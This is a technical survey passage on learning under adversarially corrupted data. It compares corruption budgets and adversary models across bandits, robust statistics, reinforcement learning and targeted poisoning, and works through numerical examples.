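Under both measures, the adversary chooses e_t(a) for every action before the learner draws one. This does not restrict a strong adversary, because it can decide in advance how it would respond to each action. Only the corruption for the action drawn counts towards C. A weak adversary must set a limit on the round's corruption that holds for every action, so the largest corruption it plans for any action counts.

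The bots on the advertising platform were meant to erase every click on the better ad. This one plan counts as 10 units of corruption under the strong measure and 50,000 under the weak measure.

A platform that counts fake clicks in its logs is estimating C. If it uses that count in a theorem stated for C_∞, it understates the attack, in this case by a factor of 5,000. Because C is never larger than C_∞, a guarantee against strong adversaries stated in terms of C still holds with C_∞ in its place. The resulting bound may be looser than necessary.

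### How rarely chosen actions amplify corruption

Many bandit algorithms estimate rewards by importance weighting, which gives a strong adversary extra influence. The learner sees only the reward of the action it took, but it needs an estimate for every action in every round. It therefore divides the observed reward by the probability with which it chose that action, and records 0 for the others. If an action has probability 0.01 and a clean reward of 0.5, its estimate is 50 in about one round out of 100 and 0 in the rest, so the estimates average to the clean reward.

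Suppose a weak adversary commits to raising this action's reward by 1 in a given round. With probability 0.01 the learner draws the action, and the estimate rises by 1/0.01 = 100. Otherwise the estimate doesn't change. One unit of corruption therefore raises the estimate by 1 on average, because the small probability cancels the large weight.

A strong adversary uses a unit of its budget only after the learner draws the action, and each unit raises the estimate by 100. A budget of 10 lasts about 1,000 rounds, because the learner draws the action about 10 times in that period. The sum of the estimates rises by 1,000, or 1 per round, so an action whose reward is always 0 appears to have a reward of 1. A weak adversary needs a budget of 1,000 to get the same result on average.

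In linear bandits, actions with similar features also provide information about each other, so the weight for an action chosen with probability p can be below 1/p. The weight reaches 1/p when the action's features have nothing in common with those of the other actions.

### The cost in linear bandits

For linear bandits with d features and fixed reward weights, Liu and colleagues determined how much each kind of corruption costs. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is

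d√T + √d · C_∞ against a weak adversary,

d√T + d · C against a strong adversary.

The first term is the bound for learning from clean data. With 100 features and a million rounds, it is about 100,000. A corruption budget of 1,000 adds about 10,000 if the adversary is weak and about 100,000 if it is strong, which doubles the bound.

Earlier work had established the rate for strong adversaries. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proved a lower bound of order dC, which holds even when the actions are d arms with no features in common. In that case K equals d, so the bound matches the factor of K in the ordinary bandit. For weak adversaries, Liu and colleagues closed the gap between the known lower bound of √d · C_∞ and the best previous upper bound of d · C_∞.

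The improvement by Liu and colleagues depends on how the learner schedules its actions. Earlier elimination algorithms worked in phases and fixed how many times to play each action in a phase. If the learner follows a predictable schedule, a weak adversary can keep C_∞ equal to C. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm must therefore lose on the order of d · C_∞. Their algorithm keeps the phases but draws an action at random from the same distribution in every round of a phase.

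#### When the clean rewards also change

In adversarial linear bandits, the reward weights may change every round in response to earlier rounds, even when the observations are not corrupted. Corruption cannot be treated as a further change in the weights, because a strong adversary's corruption depends on the action drawn and need not be linear in that action, and the learner's regret is still calculated from the clean rewards.

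Against weak adversaries, Liu and colleagues obtained the same rate here as for fixed weights. Against strong ones, they obtained only √(d³T) + dC and left open whether d√T + dC was possible. The difference is large when there are many features. With d = 100 and a million rounds, d√T is 100,000, while √(d³T) is a million, equal to the number of rounds, so the bound they obtained gives almost no information.

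Di and Gu, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, show that the better rate is possible. They give each action a number called a radius and use it to limit the weight on any observation. One unit of corruption can shift an action's estimated reward by at most three times that action's radius, whichever action the learner drew. The radius may be large for an action the learner rarely tries, but the learner knows how large it is. The learner adds a bonus to each action's estimate. This bonus grows with the radius and with C, and is large enough to offset the worst distortion. The adversary therefore cannot make the best action look bad enough for the learner to abandon it.

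The learner needs to know C to calculate the bonus. For a finite set of K actions, the regret is on the order of √(dT log K) + dC, again ignoring other logarithms. For a continuous set of actions, Di and Gu replace the set with a fine grid and apply the same algorithm, which gives d√T + dC. With 100 features and a million rounds, such a grid can have more than 10^600 points. Their result therefore settles how much regret is unavoidable, but it remains open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve it for general action sets. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm, but its bound of d³√T + d^(5/2) · C is much weaker.

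### Fixed datasets

When the data are a fixed set of samples, there are no actions to observe, so adversaries differ in whether they see the samples. An adaptive adversary sees the clean samples before deciding which to change and how. An oblivious adversary commits to its changes before the samples are drawn. It knows the learner's algorithm and the samples' distribution, but not which samples the learner will receive. It is more restricted than a weak adversary in a bandit problem, which sees everything up to the current draw.

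Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, explain the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries by the order of two conditions, "for every corruption" and "with high probability". An algorithm facing an oblivious adversary must work with high probability for each corrupted distribution taken separately, while one facing an adaptive adversary must, with high probability, receive a sample on which it works under every permitted corruption.

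They give an example in which this order matters. A program looks at a million tosses of a fair coin and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An adversary that sees the tosses can force a "yes" by changing at most 50 of them, or 0.005% of the data. An oblivious adversary with the same budget can barely affect the answer, because it can only bias the coin slightly, and that bias is small compared with the variation of about 500 heads that occurs by chance.

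The program can defend against this by counting heads only among 10,000 tosses picked at random, so that the adversary does not know which tosses will be counted. The count again varies by chance, now by about 50, and the probability of a "yes" returns to about 1%.

Blanc and colleagues proved that this kind of subsampling neutralises any adaptive adversary that only adds points. They also showed that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages, don't need subsampling. To their knowledge, every algorithm already proved robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form. They pointed out that subsampling would also fix a method for selecting relevant features that other researchers had found often failed when the adversary saw the sample.

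#### How much extra data subsampling needs

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to all algorithms and to every type of change, including deletions and replacements. Suppose an algorithm uses n samples and works against an oblivious adversary. If it instead collects m samples and runs on a random n of them, it performs almost equally well against the adaptive adversary, provided that m is of the order of

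n⁴ (ln k)² / δ⁴.

Here k is the number of values the adversary can give any one point, including its original value, and δ is the permitted difference in the probability of success.

The formula is polynomial in n, so theorists regard the two adversaries as equivalent, but the sample sizes it gives are enormous. If the adversary can only delete points, k is 2, since each point is either kept or deleted. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula then gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples, before any constant factor, so the theorem does not guarantee protection at ordinary sample sizes. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, and Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling even if they are unsure which adversary they face.

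Some increase in sample size is unavoidable when the adversary is adaptive rather than oblivious. Blanc and Valiant give an example in which the learner must estimate the size of an unknown subset of M possible values from samples drawn uniformly from that subset. On the order of √M samples are enough under oblivious deletions, but adaptive deletions raise the requirement to the order of M, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million values, that means about a thousand samples against about a million. The smaller number is enough because smaller subsets produce more repeated values, so the learner can estimate the subset's size from the repeats. These repeats can be rare. In a sample of 10,000 from a million equally likely values, only about 50 pairs match. An adversary that sees the sample can remove every match by deleting about 0.5% of the points, whereas an oblivious adversary cannot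 know which values will repeat.

#### Whether secrecy helps

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a standard statistical problem. The learner receives normally distributed data in d dimensions, with a fraction ε corrupted, and must decide whether the true mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. An adaptive adversary can calculate which way the sample average happens to point and add samples that lengthen or cancel it. An oblivious adversary has to guess the direction. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples required are

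max{√d/α², dε²/α⁴} against an adaptive adversary,

max{√d/α², dε³/α⁴, min{d^(2/3) ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²}} against an oblivious one.

With a million dimensions, 1% corruption and α = 0.1, the first formula gives 1,000,000 samples and the second about 215,000. The related problem of estimating the mean to within α has no such gap. It takes on the order of d/α² samples, or 100 million, in both cases.

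Canonne and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against data poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that secrecy does not add much robustness. They disagree mainly about what counts as a large difference. A factor of five is negligible in a polynomial equivalence, but it may decide whether someone with a fixed dataset can run the test at all. However, the test that needs fewer samples takes impractically long to compute. Canonne and colleagues found an efficient test that matches the adaptive rate, and strong evidence that no efficient test can do better even against an oblivious adversary. So in this problem, a learner with realistic computing power probably gains little from secrecy.

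#### Where no amount of data is enough

Subsampling can fail completely when the number of possible values is unlimited. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study learners that must estimate a whole distribution, knowing only that it belongs to a certain class. The adversary's budget is the number of points it adds or removes, as a share of the clean sample. In their setting, a learner is robust if, with enough data, its error falls to at most a constant multiple of this share.

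Earlier work had shown that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not always when it removes them. Lechner and colleagues take a class from that work and construct an adaptive adversary that defeats every learner for it just by adding points. They start from an adversary that makes samples from two quite different distributions look alike by deleting from one sample the points that would distinguish it from the other. Their own adversary achieves the same effect by adding such points to the other sample. It does not need to know the true distribution, and collecting more data does not help the learner.

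This does not contradict the equivalence theorem, because the required sample size m grows with ln k, and k has no limit in their example. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived. Data stored on a computer have a finite number of possible values, so ln k grows only in proportion to the number of bits in each sample.

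## A bounded total or arbitrary replacement of a fraction

Bandit budgets usually limit the total size of the changes. Budgets for fixed datasets usually limit the contamination fraction ε, the share of samples an adversary may replace with arbitrary data. With ε = 1%, an adversary could completely rewrite 100 of 10,000 patient records but could not add a tenth of a unit to every record. A limit on total size might instead allow the small change to every record and forbid the complete rewrites.

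### How the fraction models differ

Huber's contamination model, the oldest, draws every sample from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary chooses Q without seeing the data, and it can only add outliers, never remove a clean sample. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, the model puts no cap on the number of outliers, although N samples contain εN on average. With ε = 1% and 1,000 samples, about one dataset in 20 has more than 15.

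A slightly stronger adversary may replace P with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. This adversary can remove probability as well as add it, for instance by making high values rarer, but it still acts before the samples are drawn.

Under malicious noise, each labelled example is selected independently with probability η, and the adversary replaces both the instance and the label of every selected example. In work on labelled data, η usually denotes this rate and ε the learner's error. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, and it cannot choose which examples are selected.

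In the nasty noise model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, but the number of corrupted examples still follows the coin-toss distribution. Strong contamination gives the adversary the same freedom but sets a fixed cap on that number. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it as an adversary that inspects n samples, removes up to εn of them and replaces them with arbitrary points. Blanc and Valiant treat strong contamination and nasty noise as two names for the same adversary.

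The freedom to choose which records to corrupt matters most for rare cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients in a trial had a dangerous side effect. At a corruption rate of 1%, a nasty adversary can delete all 100 reports. A malicious adversary can overwrite only about one of them, because the records it can change are selected at random. It can use its other replacements to insert false records of patients who took the drug safely, but about 99 genuine reports remain.

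| Model | Which samples change | What the adversary sees first | Error that no learner can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | A random share, ε on average | The clean distribution | Order of ε for the mean of normal data |
| Total variation | A random share, chosen partly by value | The clean distribution | Order of ε for the mean of normal data |
| Malicious | Each with probability η | Earlier examples | η/(1 − η) for classification |
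| Nasty | The adversary's choice, with a random total averaging ηn | The whole sample | 2η for classification |
| Strong | The adversary's choice, up to εn | The whole sample | Order of ε for the mean of normal data |

### Where the unavoidable errors come from

The two classification limits apply to learners that output a fixed rule, and to any concept class that meets mild conditions. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits the malicious limit to Kearns and Li and the nasty limit to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. Both limits hold because an adversary can make the labels of one particular instance uninformative.

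Suppose η = 10% and two candidate concepts disagree only on an instance x that makes up 20% of the data. A nasty adversary relabels half the copies of x. The learner then sees x with each label equally often, whichever concept is true. Its rule must give x a single label, so under one of the two concepts it is wrong on 20% of future data, which is 2η.

A malicious adversary cannot choose to relabel copies of x, so it has to add new ones with the opposite label. If x makes up 11.1% of the clean data and the coin leaves 90% of the examples alone, genuine copies of x fill 10% of the sample. The adversary can match them by using its whole 10% on copies with the opposite label. The learner then cannot tell which label is correct, so its error can be 11.1%, or η/(1 − η). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the same limit in terms of the malicious rate. Accuracy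 ε is out of reach once that rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more, however large the sample. A learner that guesses at random whenever it meets x halves this error, because it is wrong on half of those instances whichever label is correct.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe how an adversary can make two normal distributions with different means indistinguishable in Huber's model, the weakest in the table. If the means are a distance of order ε apart, the adversary can choose an outlier distribution for each that makes the two mixtures the same. With a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 1%, this works for means about 0.025 apart, so every estimator must be off by about 0.013 in at least one of the two cases.

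The floor rises when the learner knows less about the clean data. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, Diakonikolas and Kane give a floor of order σ√ε. At 1% corruption this is a tenth of a standard deviation instead of about a hundredth, because the adversary can hide changes among rare, extreme values that might be genuine. With no assumption at all, no finite error can be guaranteed. Their example is a distribution that puts a share ε of its probability on a single point, which is also its mean. On clean data the learner can find that point by drawing samples until a value repeats, but an adversary can remove all trace of it by deleting those samples.

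#### Whether nasty noise is harder in practice

A learner with unlimited computing time can reach an error on the order of η under both malicious and nasty noise by searching for the concept that agrees with the most examples. Blanc and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of noise remain similarly hard to learn under for algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

Any efficient learner that handles malicious noise for every distribution of instances can be converted into one that handles nasty noise. Deleting examples of some kind has the same effect as making that kind rarer, and such a learner must already cope with that. If the original learner has error e under malicious noise, the converted one has error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. At η = 10%, the best possible error under malicious noise is 11.1%, which becomes 20% after conversion. This equals the limit for fixed rules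 under nasty noise.

If the algorithm needs to work for only one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any ratio r there is a class that efficient algorithms can learn at some malicious noise rate but not at even 1/r of that rate under nasty noise. Each concept in the class contains a secret key, and the labels encode its bits. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts a bit, but the learner then sees both versions and knows not to trust that bit, whereas a nasty adversary can flip the bit without leaving a contradiction. The authors call this class artificial, and they prove that the tolerable rates differ by a factor of at most about two for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples.

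### The mean, the median and the two budgets

Suppose a learner has 1,000 samples from a standard normal distribution and is estimating its centre. An adversary under strong contamination with ε = 1% replaces ten of them. If it sets all ten to 1,000,000, the average rises to about 10,000, and larger values would raise it further. The median barely moves. If the adversary replaces the ten lowest samples with values above all the others, the new median is the sample that was about 510th from the bottom, which is about 0.025 however large the replacement values are.

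If 1,000 samples lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary can change any number of them by a total of at most 10, their average can move by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01.

The median does worse than the average here. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 141 of them lie between 0.5 and 0.641. The adversary can raise all of these to 0.641, a change of about 0.07 each on average and 10 in total. This moves the median by 0.14, which is 14 times as far as the same total can move the average. So the standard advice to use the median on suspect data suits an adversary that makes a few large changes, but the average is the better choice when many small changes are expected.

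| Budget for 1,000 samples, evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Largest move of the average | Largest move of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 10 samples with any number | No limit | 0.01 |
| Replace 10 samples with values between 0 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change any samples by a total of 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The middle row uses the same fraction as the first, but the average is now safe because the range of permitted values limits how far one sample can move it. A claim that a method tolerates 1% corruption is therefore incomplete without the range of permitted values.

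### Converting between C and ε

A total corruption of C = 100 over 10,000 rounds could come from shifting 100 rounds by 1 each or all 10,000 rounds by 0.01 each, so the share of corrupted rounds could be 1% or 100%.

Shifting the rewards in every round can be just as harmful. Two ads that draw clicks from 5% and 3% of visitors look identical if the adversary lowers the first average by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01 on every page view. C counts only the largest change to any arm in a round, so this attack uses a budget of 100. The platform cannot tell which ad is better, and in one of the two cases it loses at least 100 clicks on average. A theorem about ε-contamination would give the platform no guarantee, because every round is corrupt.

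If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, replacing them in a fraction ε of T rounds changes them by at most εT in total. A guarantee for a total budget of C = εT therefore also covers the fraction budget, provided it allows the adversary to see as much before acting. The reverse does not hold, because an adversary with a total budget of C can spread small changes over every round. If rewards are unbounded, the first conversion fails too, because replacing a single reward can change it by more than any fixed total.

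Clipping implausible rewards, as Wei and colleagues suggest, makes it possible again to convert ε to C. Suppose the clean rewards have averages between 0 and 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over a million rounds, the range from −6 to 7 would contain every clean reward with a probability of at least 99.8%. Clipping to this range turns a forged reward of a million into 7. Because the range is 13 wide, one forgery can change a reward by at most 13, and forging 1% of the rounds adds at most 130,000 to C. Clipping doesn't prevent the shift of 0.01, because the shifted rewards almost always stay inside the range.

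Clipping protects much less when each sample has many measurements. A sample of 10,000 independent standard normal measurements typically lies about 100 from the true mean. An outlier at the same distance does not stand out, but if 1% of the samples are outliers in the same direction, they move the average by about 1. Taking the median of each measurement separately can also give an error of this order, ε√d for a fraction ε of outliers and d measurements. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the first efficient estimator whose error depends only on ε appeared in a 2016 paper they wrote with four colleagues.

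Blanc and Valiant's framework makes it possible to write both budgets in the same form. The adversary pays a price ρ(x, y) for changing a sample from x to y, and the average price over all n samples may not exceed 1. The two budgets correspond to

ρ(x, y) = 1/ε for any change at all (a fraction ε),

ρ(x, y) = |x − y|/b (a total of bn).

Blanc and Valiant give the first formula, and the second follows from their definition. Suppose ε and b are both 0.01 and there are 1,000 samples, which gives the adversary an allowance of 1,000 units. Raising a value from 0.5 to 0.6 uses 100 units under the fraction budget and 10 under the total budget, so the adversary can do it 10 times under the fraction budget and 100 times under the total budget. Raising a value from 0.5 to 1,000 still uses 100 units under the fraction budget, but under the total budget it would take nearly 100,000, far more than the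 allowance. The definition can also forbid a change by making it use infinitely many units. Blanc and Valiant use this to describe agnostic noise, where the adversary may alter labels but not the instances they belong to.

A budget can also limit both the number and the size of the changes. Boushehrian and Najafi (2025), in *Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations*, let an adversary alter at most s samples and shift each coordinate of those samples by at most C. (C is a limit per sample here, not a total.) To learn the distribution to accuracy ε, with d the number of coordinates, their method needs extra samples on the order of

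(τs + ts + ds²)/ε² · log(1 + C),

where τ and t describe how compactly a few samples can summarise the distribution. Raising C from 10 to 1,000 multiplies this by less than three, while doubling s can quadruple it. Because of the s² term, s can grow only about as fast as the square root of the sample size, so the theorem covers a small number of altered samples but not a fixed percentage of a growing dataset.

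### What happens as the data grow

Collecting more data does not remove the error caused by corrupting a fixed fraction ε of it. An adversary who replaces 1% of the samples from a normal distribution can shift the median by 0.025. With 1,000 samples, the median also varies by about 0.04 through chance alone, so the corruption is hard to notice. With a million samples, chance variation falls to about 0.001, but the adversary now replaces 10,000 samples and the shift is still 0.025. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) regards Huber's model as quite pessimistic for practical purposes.

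If the total corruption grows more slowly than the data, the corruption per round shrinks as the data grows. The table gives the corruption per round for three budgets that start out equal.

| Rounds T | C fixed at 100 | C = √T | C = 1% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

In the first two columns, the learner's average loss per round can shrink to zero even if the total damage keeps growing. The third column amounts to a contamination fraction. Wei and colleagues' algorithm for episodic problems with few states and actions has regret of order √T + C, ignoring other factors. Dividing by T gives 1/√T + C/T, and if C is 1% of T, the second term stays at 1% however large T gets.

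Whether to assume a bounded total or a fixed fraction depends on the source of the corruption. An advertiser that pays for 5,000 fake page views adds a fixed number of corrupted records, which become a smaller share of the data as the platform grows. A fault that spoils one sensor reading in a hundred, or a group of dishonest users that grows in proportion to the site, corrupts a fixed share. Anyone who assumes that the total grows more slowly than the data therefore needs a reason to think that the attacker will not keep pace.

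### Reinforcement learning with a corrupted fraction

Early guarantees for corrupted episodes, like that of Lykouris and colleagues, assumed that the total number of corrupted episodes, C, grows slowly with the number of episodes, T. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the Lykouris guarantee, roughly C√T, gives no information once C reaches about √T. If factors such as episode length are ignored, that is 1,000 corrupted episodes in a million, or 0.1%.

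They study an adversary that may corrupt a fixed share ε of the episodes. At each step it sees the state, the action, the true reward and the true next state, and it can replace the last two with anything. They prove that for any algorithm there is a decision process in which, with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm fails to find a policy within

ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best one. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.95, that is 20 steps. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can be worth up to 20, and 1% corruption makes a loss of 0.1 unavoidable. The proof uses two decision processes with no policy that is good in both, and an adversary that can make either look like the other.

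The same paper also gives upper bounds for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its estimated reward. If the corrupted rewards are bounded, the standard natural policy gradient method finds a policy within the order of √ε of the best. If they can be arbitrarily large, a modified algorithm achieves ε^(1/4) without needing to know ε. At 1% corruption, these are 0.1 and about 0.32 before other factors, so in principle the bounds could be improved towards the order of ε. However, the same group later acknowledged that the results require an exploration policy that already visits the relevant states often enough.

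#### Offline data and coverage

That later paper, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), considers a fixed file of records, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The adversary inspects the file and replaces any fraction ε of the records. The authors prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of dHε, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features, or the number of state-action combinations if the learner treats each one separately.

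The factor d appears because the adversary can spend its whole budget on the part of the data with the fewest records. Suppose a trial has 10 patient conditions and 5 doses, which makes 50 combinations, so d = 50. At least one combination accounts for no more than 2% of the records. An adversary with ε = 1% can forge half of the records for that combination and make a useless dose look excellent. The learner cannot tell whether the dose is excellent or the records are false, so either conclusion may be wrong. In a 20-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's argument gives a loss of up to 50 × 20 × 0.01 / 2 = 5, out of a possible 20.

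With 100 combinations, the same 1% could replace every record of the rarest one. The authors conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. Better planning of the trial would not help, because the bound holds even if the learner decides how often to sample each combination. It also holds if the adversary changes only rewards and never sees the file. By contrast, the error in estimating the mean of normal data need not grow with the number of measurements, because every sample contributes to a single estimate. The trial has 50 separate averages to estimate, each from its own part of the file.

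Coverage measures how well the file represents the thinnest part. Zhang and colleagues write it as ξ, which for separate combinations is the share of records belonging to the rarest. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode and estimates the value of each action with a regression method that tolerates outliers. Its loss has one part that shrinks as the file grows and another that does not,

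(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ is the noise in the rewards. The bound says nothing useful unless ε is below ξ, since otherwise the adversary can overwrite everything known about the rarest case.

The two bounds depend on d and ε in the same way but on H differently. For the trial with 50 combinations, ξ is at most 1/50, so the permanent part of the guarantee is at least 20³ × 0.01 × 50 = 4,000, ignoring constants, although no policy can earn more than 20. The corruption would have to fall from 1% to about 0.005% to bring this part down to 20. The lower bound is therefore a reason for concern in such a trial, and the upper bound is too loose to allay it.

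If the data do not cover every combination, the algorithm avoids actions that the data cover poorly by subtracting a penalty from their estimated value. It has to know ε to set the penalty, and Zhang and colleagues show that no offline method can adapt to an unknown ε in general. Online learners can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption, as several of the bandit algorithms do.

### When the attacker picks the test point

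An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as whether a bank's model approves a particular loan application. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test point and changes the training data to make the model wrong on that point. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody studied this problem in 2021, and Hanneke and colleagues in 2022. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) describes it as significantly harder than problems in which the test point is drawn independently of the corruption.

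The usual guarantees limit the average error under the worst single corruption. A targeted attacker can choose a different corruption for each test point. For a learned rule h, the two errors are

the largest value, over all permitted corruptions, of the probability that h is wrong at a random x,

the probability, over a random x, that some permitted corruption makes h wrong at x.

Targeted error is never smaller than average error and can be far larger. Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled examples lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner gives each new point the label of the nearest example. With a budget of one example, an attacker can make the learner wrong at any chosen point by adding a mislabelled example right beside it, so the targeted error is 100%. The average error is only 0.05%, because the added example affects just half of the gap between two neighbours.

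A bank that tests the poisoned model on a million ordinary applications would find about 500 mistakes and might well accept that rate. But the rate doesn't show whether an attacker chose which applications the model gets wrong. Protection against a targeted attack requires a guarantee for the individual prediction, such as a certificate, a proof that no change to a stated number of training samples can alter that prediction.

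### Budgets that a single percentage cannot describe

#### Unequal corruption rates

Most fraction models assume that every sample is equally suspect. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give sample i its own known probability λ_i of being corrupt, as might suit records pooled from several hospitals. For estimating the mean of data that lie within a distance r of zero, they show that the best achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor,

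r² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most t. The learner picks a threshold t, averages the samples below it and throws the rest away.

Suppose one hospital supplies 1,000 records with a corruption rate of 1% and another supplies 100,000 with a rate of 20%. Using only the first hospital gives 1/1,000 + 0.01² = 0.0011, while using both gives about 0.04, so the learner should discard the second hospital's records, which are 99% of its data. If the second hospital's rate were 2%, using both would give about 0.0004, and its records would be worth keeping. The two choices are equally good when the second hospital's rate is about 3.3%. A model with one corruption rate for the whole pool would have a rate close to 20%, which would hide the fact that the first hospital's records are enough for a good estimate.

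Chaudhuri and colleagues need to know the rates only to within a constant factor, and a hospital might be able to estimate them that closely from past audits. For normally distributed data with d measurements per sample, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d, so discarding the worst samples may not be optimal.

#### Correct labels on badly chosen examples

An adversary can harm a learner even if every example it adds is correctly labeled. In the model of Larsen and colleagues, the adversary sees n clean examples and then adds others of its choice, with their correct labels. The learner's error is still measured on new points from the clean distribution. This corruption would be zero under a budget that counted wrong labels.

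The effect depends almost entirely on the learning algorithm. On clean data, the best achievable error is of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class of rules can produce. The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves this rate, but its guarantee requires the new point to be statistically interchangeable with the training examples, and the additions break that symmetry. For one class of VC dimension 1, n added examples force its error up to 1/4, however large n is. Several other optimal algorithms take a majority vote among rules trained on different subsets, and a constant number of additions can make them suboptimal too, but only by a logarithmic factor.

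A learner that picks any rule consistent with all the labels has error at most on the order of d log(n/d)/n, no matter how many examples the adversary adds. The added examples are correctly labeled, so they can never rule out the true rule. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the optimal rate is about 0.1% and this bound is about 0.7%, ignoring constants. Larsen and colleagues do not know whether any algorithm can close that gap. If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the clean examples, the one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves the optimal rate.

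#### A finite budget or none

Corruption can make some goals unreachable even when the corrupted share of the data shrinks to zero. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that reads an endless stream of pairs. In each pair, exactly one item belongs to an unknown target set, but the learner is not told which. It must eventually name the target set and never change its answer after that.

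A learner can identify some classes of sets despite any finite number of false pairs. Suppose each candidate set contains every item except one. Every true pair has one member outside the set, so it must include the missing item. The learner counts, for each item, how many pairs do not contain it. The count for the missing item stops growing once the false pairs run out, while the count for every other item keeps growing, so the learner succeeds without knowing the number of false pairs. For a known budget of k false pairs, Li and colleagues characterise exactly which classes a learner can identify. One of their conditions is that any two candidate sets must share at least 2k + 1 items unless one contains the other.

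If the budget grows without limit, however slowly, the learner can no longer tell any two candidates apart. Even a budget of log log n after n pairs is enough, though it allows only about three false pairs in the first billion. The adversary can repeat pairs that fit both candidates until its budget rises by one, then add a pair that is false for one of them. By repeating this, it eventually shows every item the stream must contain, and the whole stream is permitted for both candidates.

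## How to read a guarantee stated in terms of a budget

A guarantee for corrupted data is an upper bound on regret. It usually has one part for the regret on clean data and another that grows with the total corruption C. If T is the number of rounds, corruption adds to the clean regret in the bound √T + C and multiplies it in the bound C√T. With a million rounds and C = 100, the first bound is 1,100 and the second is 100,000. Where C appears in the bound depends mostly on the algorithm's method of limiting the effect of corruption.

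### How early corruption defeats arm elimination

Active arm elimination permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. After n plays, the interval extends about √(ln T/n) to either side of the arm's average. On clean data, an arm whose mean reward is Δ below the best arm's gets about ln T/Δ² plays, up to a constant factor, and so adds about ln T/Δ to the learner's regret. The algorithm's final choice therefore depends on a short early phase.

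Suppose one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and T is a million. The arms' confidence intervals separate after the learner has played each arm 56 times. If an adversary swaps the two rewards in the first 112 rounds, the learner drops the good arm and earns nothing in the remaining 999,888 rounds.

The two ads that draw clicks from 5% and 3% of visitors are harder to tell apart, so it takes more corruption to reverse their order. If bots erase every click on the better ad, the platform drops it after showing each ad about 61,000 times, by which point the bots have erased about 3,100 clicks. The platform then shows the worse ad for the rest of the million page views and loses about 18,800 clicks in total, compared with about 2,800 on clean data.

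Lykouris and colleagues find the same weakness in upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which always play the arm with the highest plausible average reward. They are also deterministic, so an adversary can predict the next arm and corrupt only the rounds that matter.

Widening each interval by C/n prevents the attack, but it increases the learner's loss even if nobody attacks. For the two ads, an assumed budget of 1,000 raises the loss on clean data from about 2,800 clicks to about 6,100. If the platform assumes a budget of 5,000, the intervals are still too wide to separate the ads after a million page views, so the platform shows both ads equally often and loses 10,000 clicks.

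### Layers of increasing caution

Lykouris and his co-authors avoid most of this penalty by keeping parallel copies of the learner. If C is known, two copies are enough. In each round, the learner runs a slow copy with probability 1/C and a fast copy otherwise, and each copy uses only the data from its own rounds. With 99% probability, the slow copy's data contain at most about eight units of corruption, however large C is, so widening its confidence intervals by a small extra amount that does not depend on C protects it.

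For an unknown C, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, called layers:

1. In each round, it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and gives any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. The chosen layer plays whichever of its remaining arms it has played least, then updates its own averages.
3. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well.
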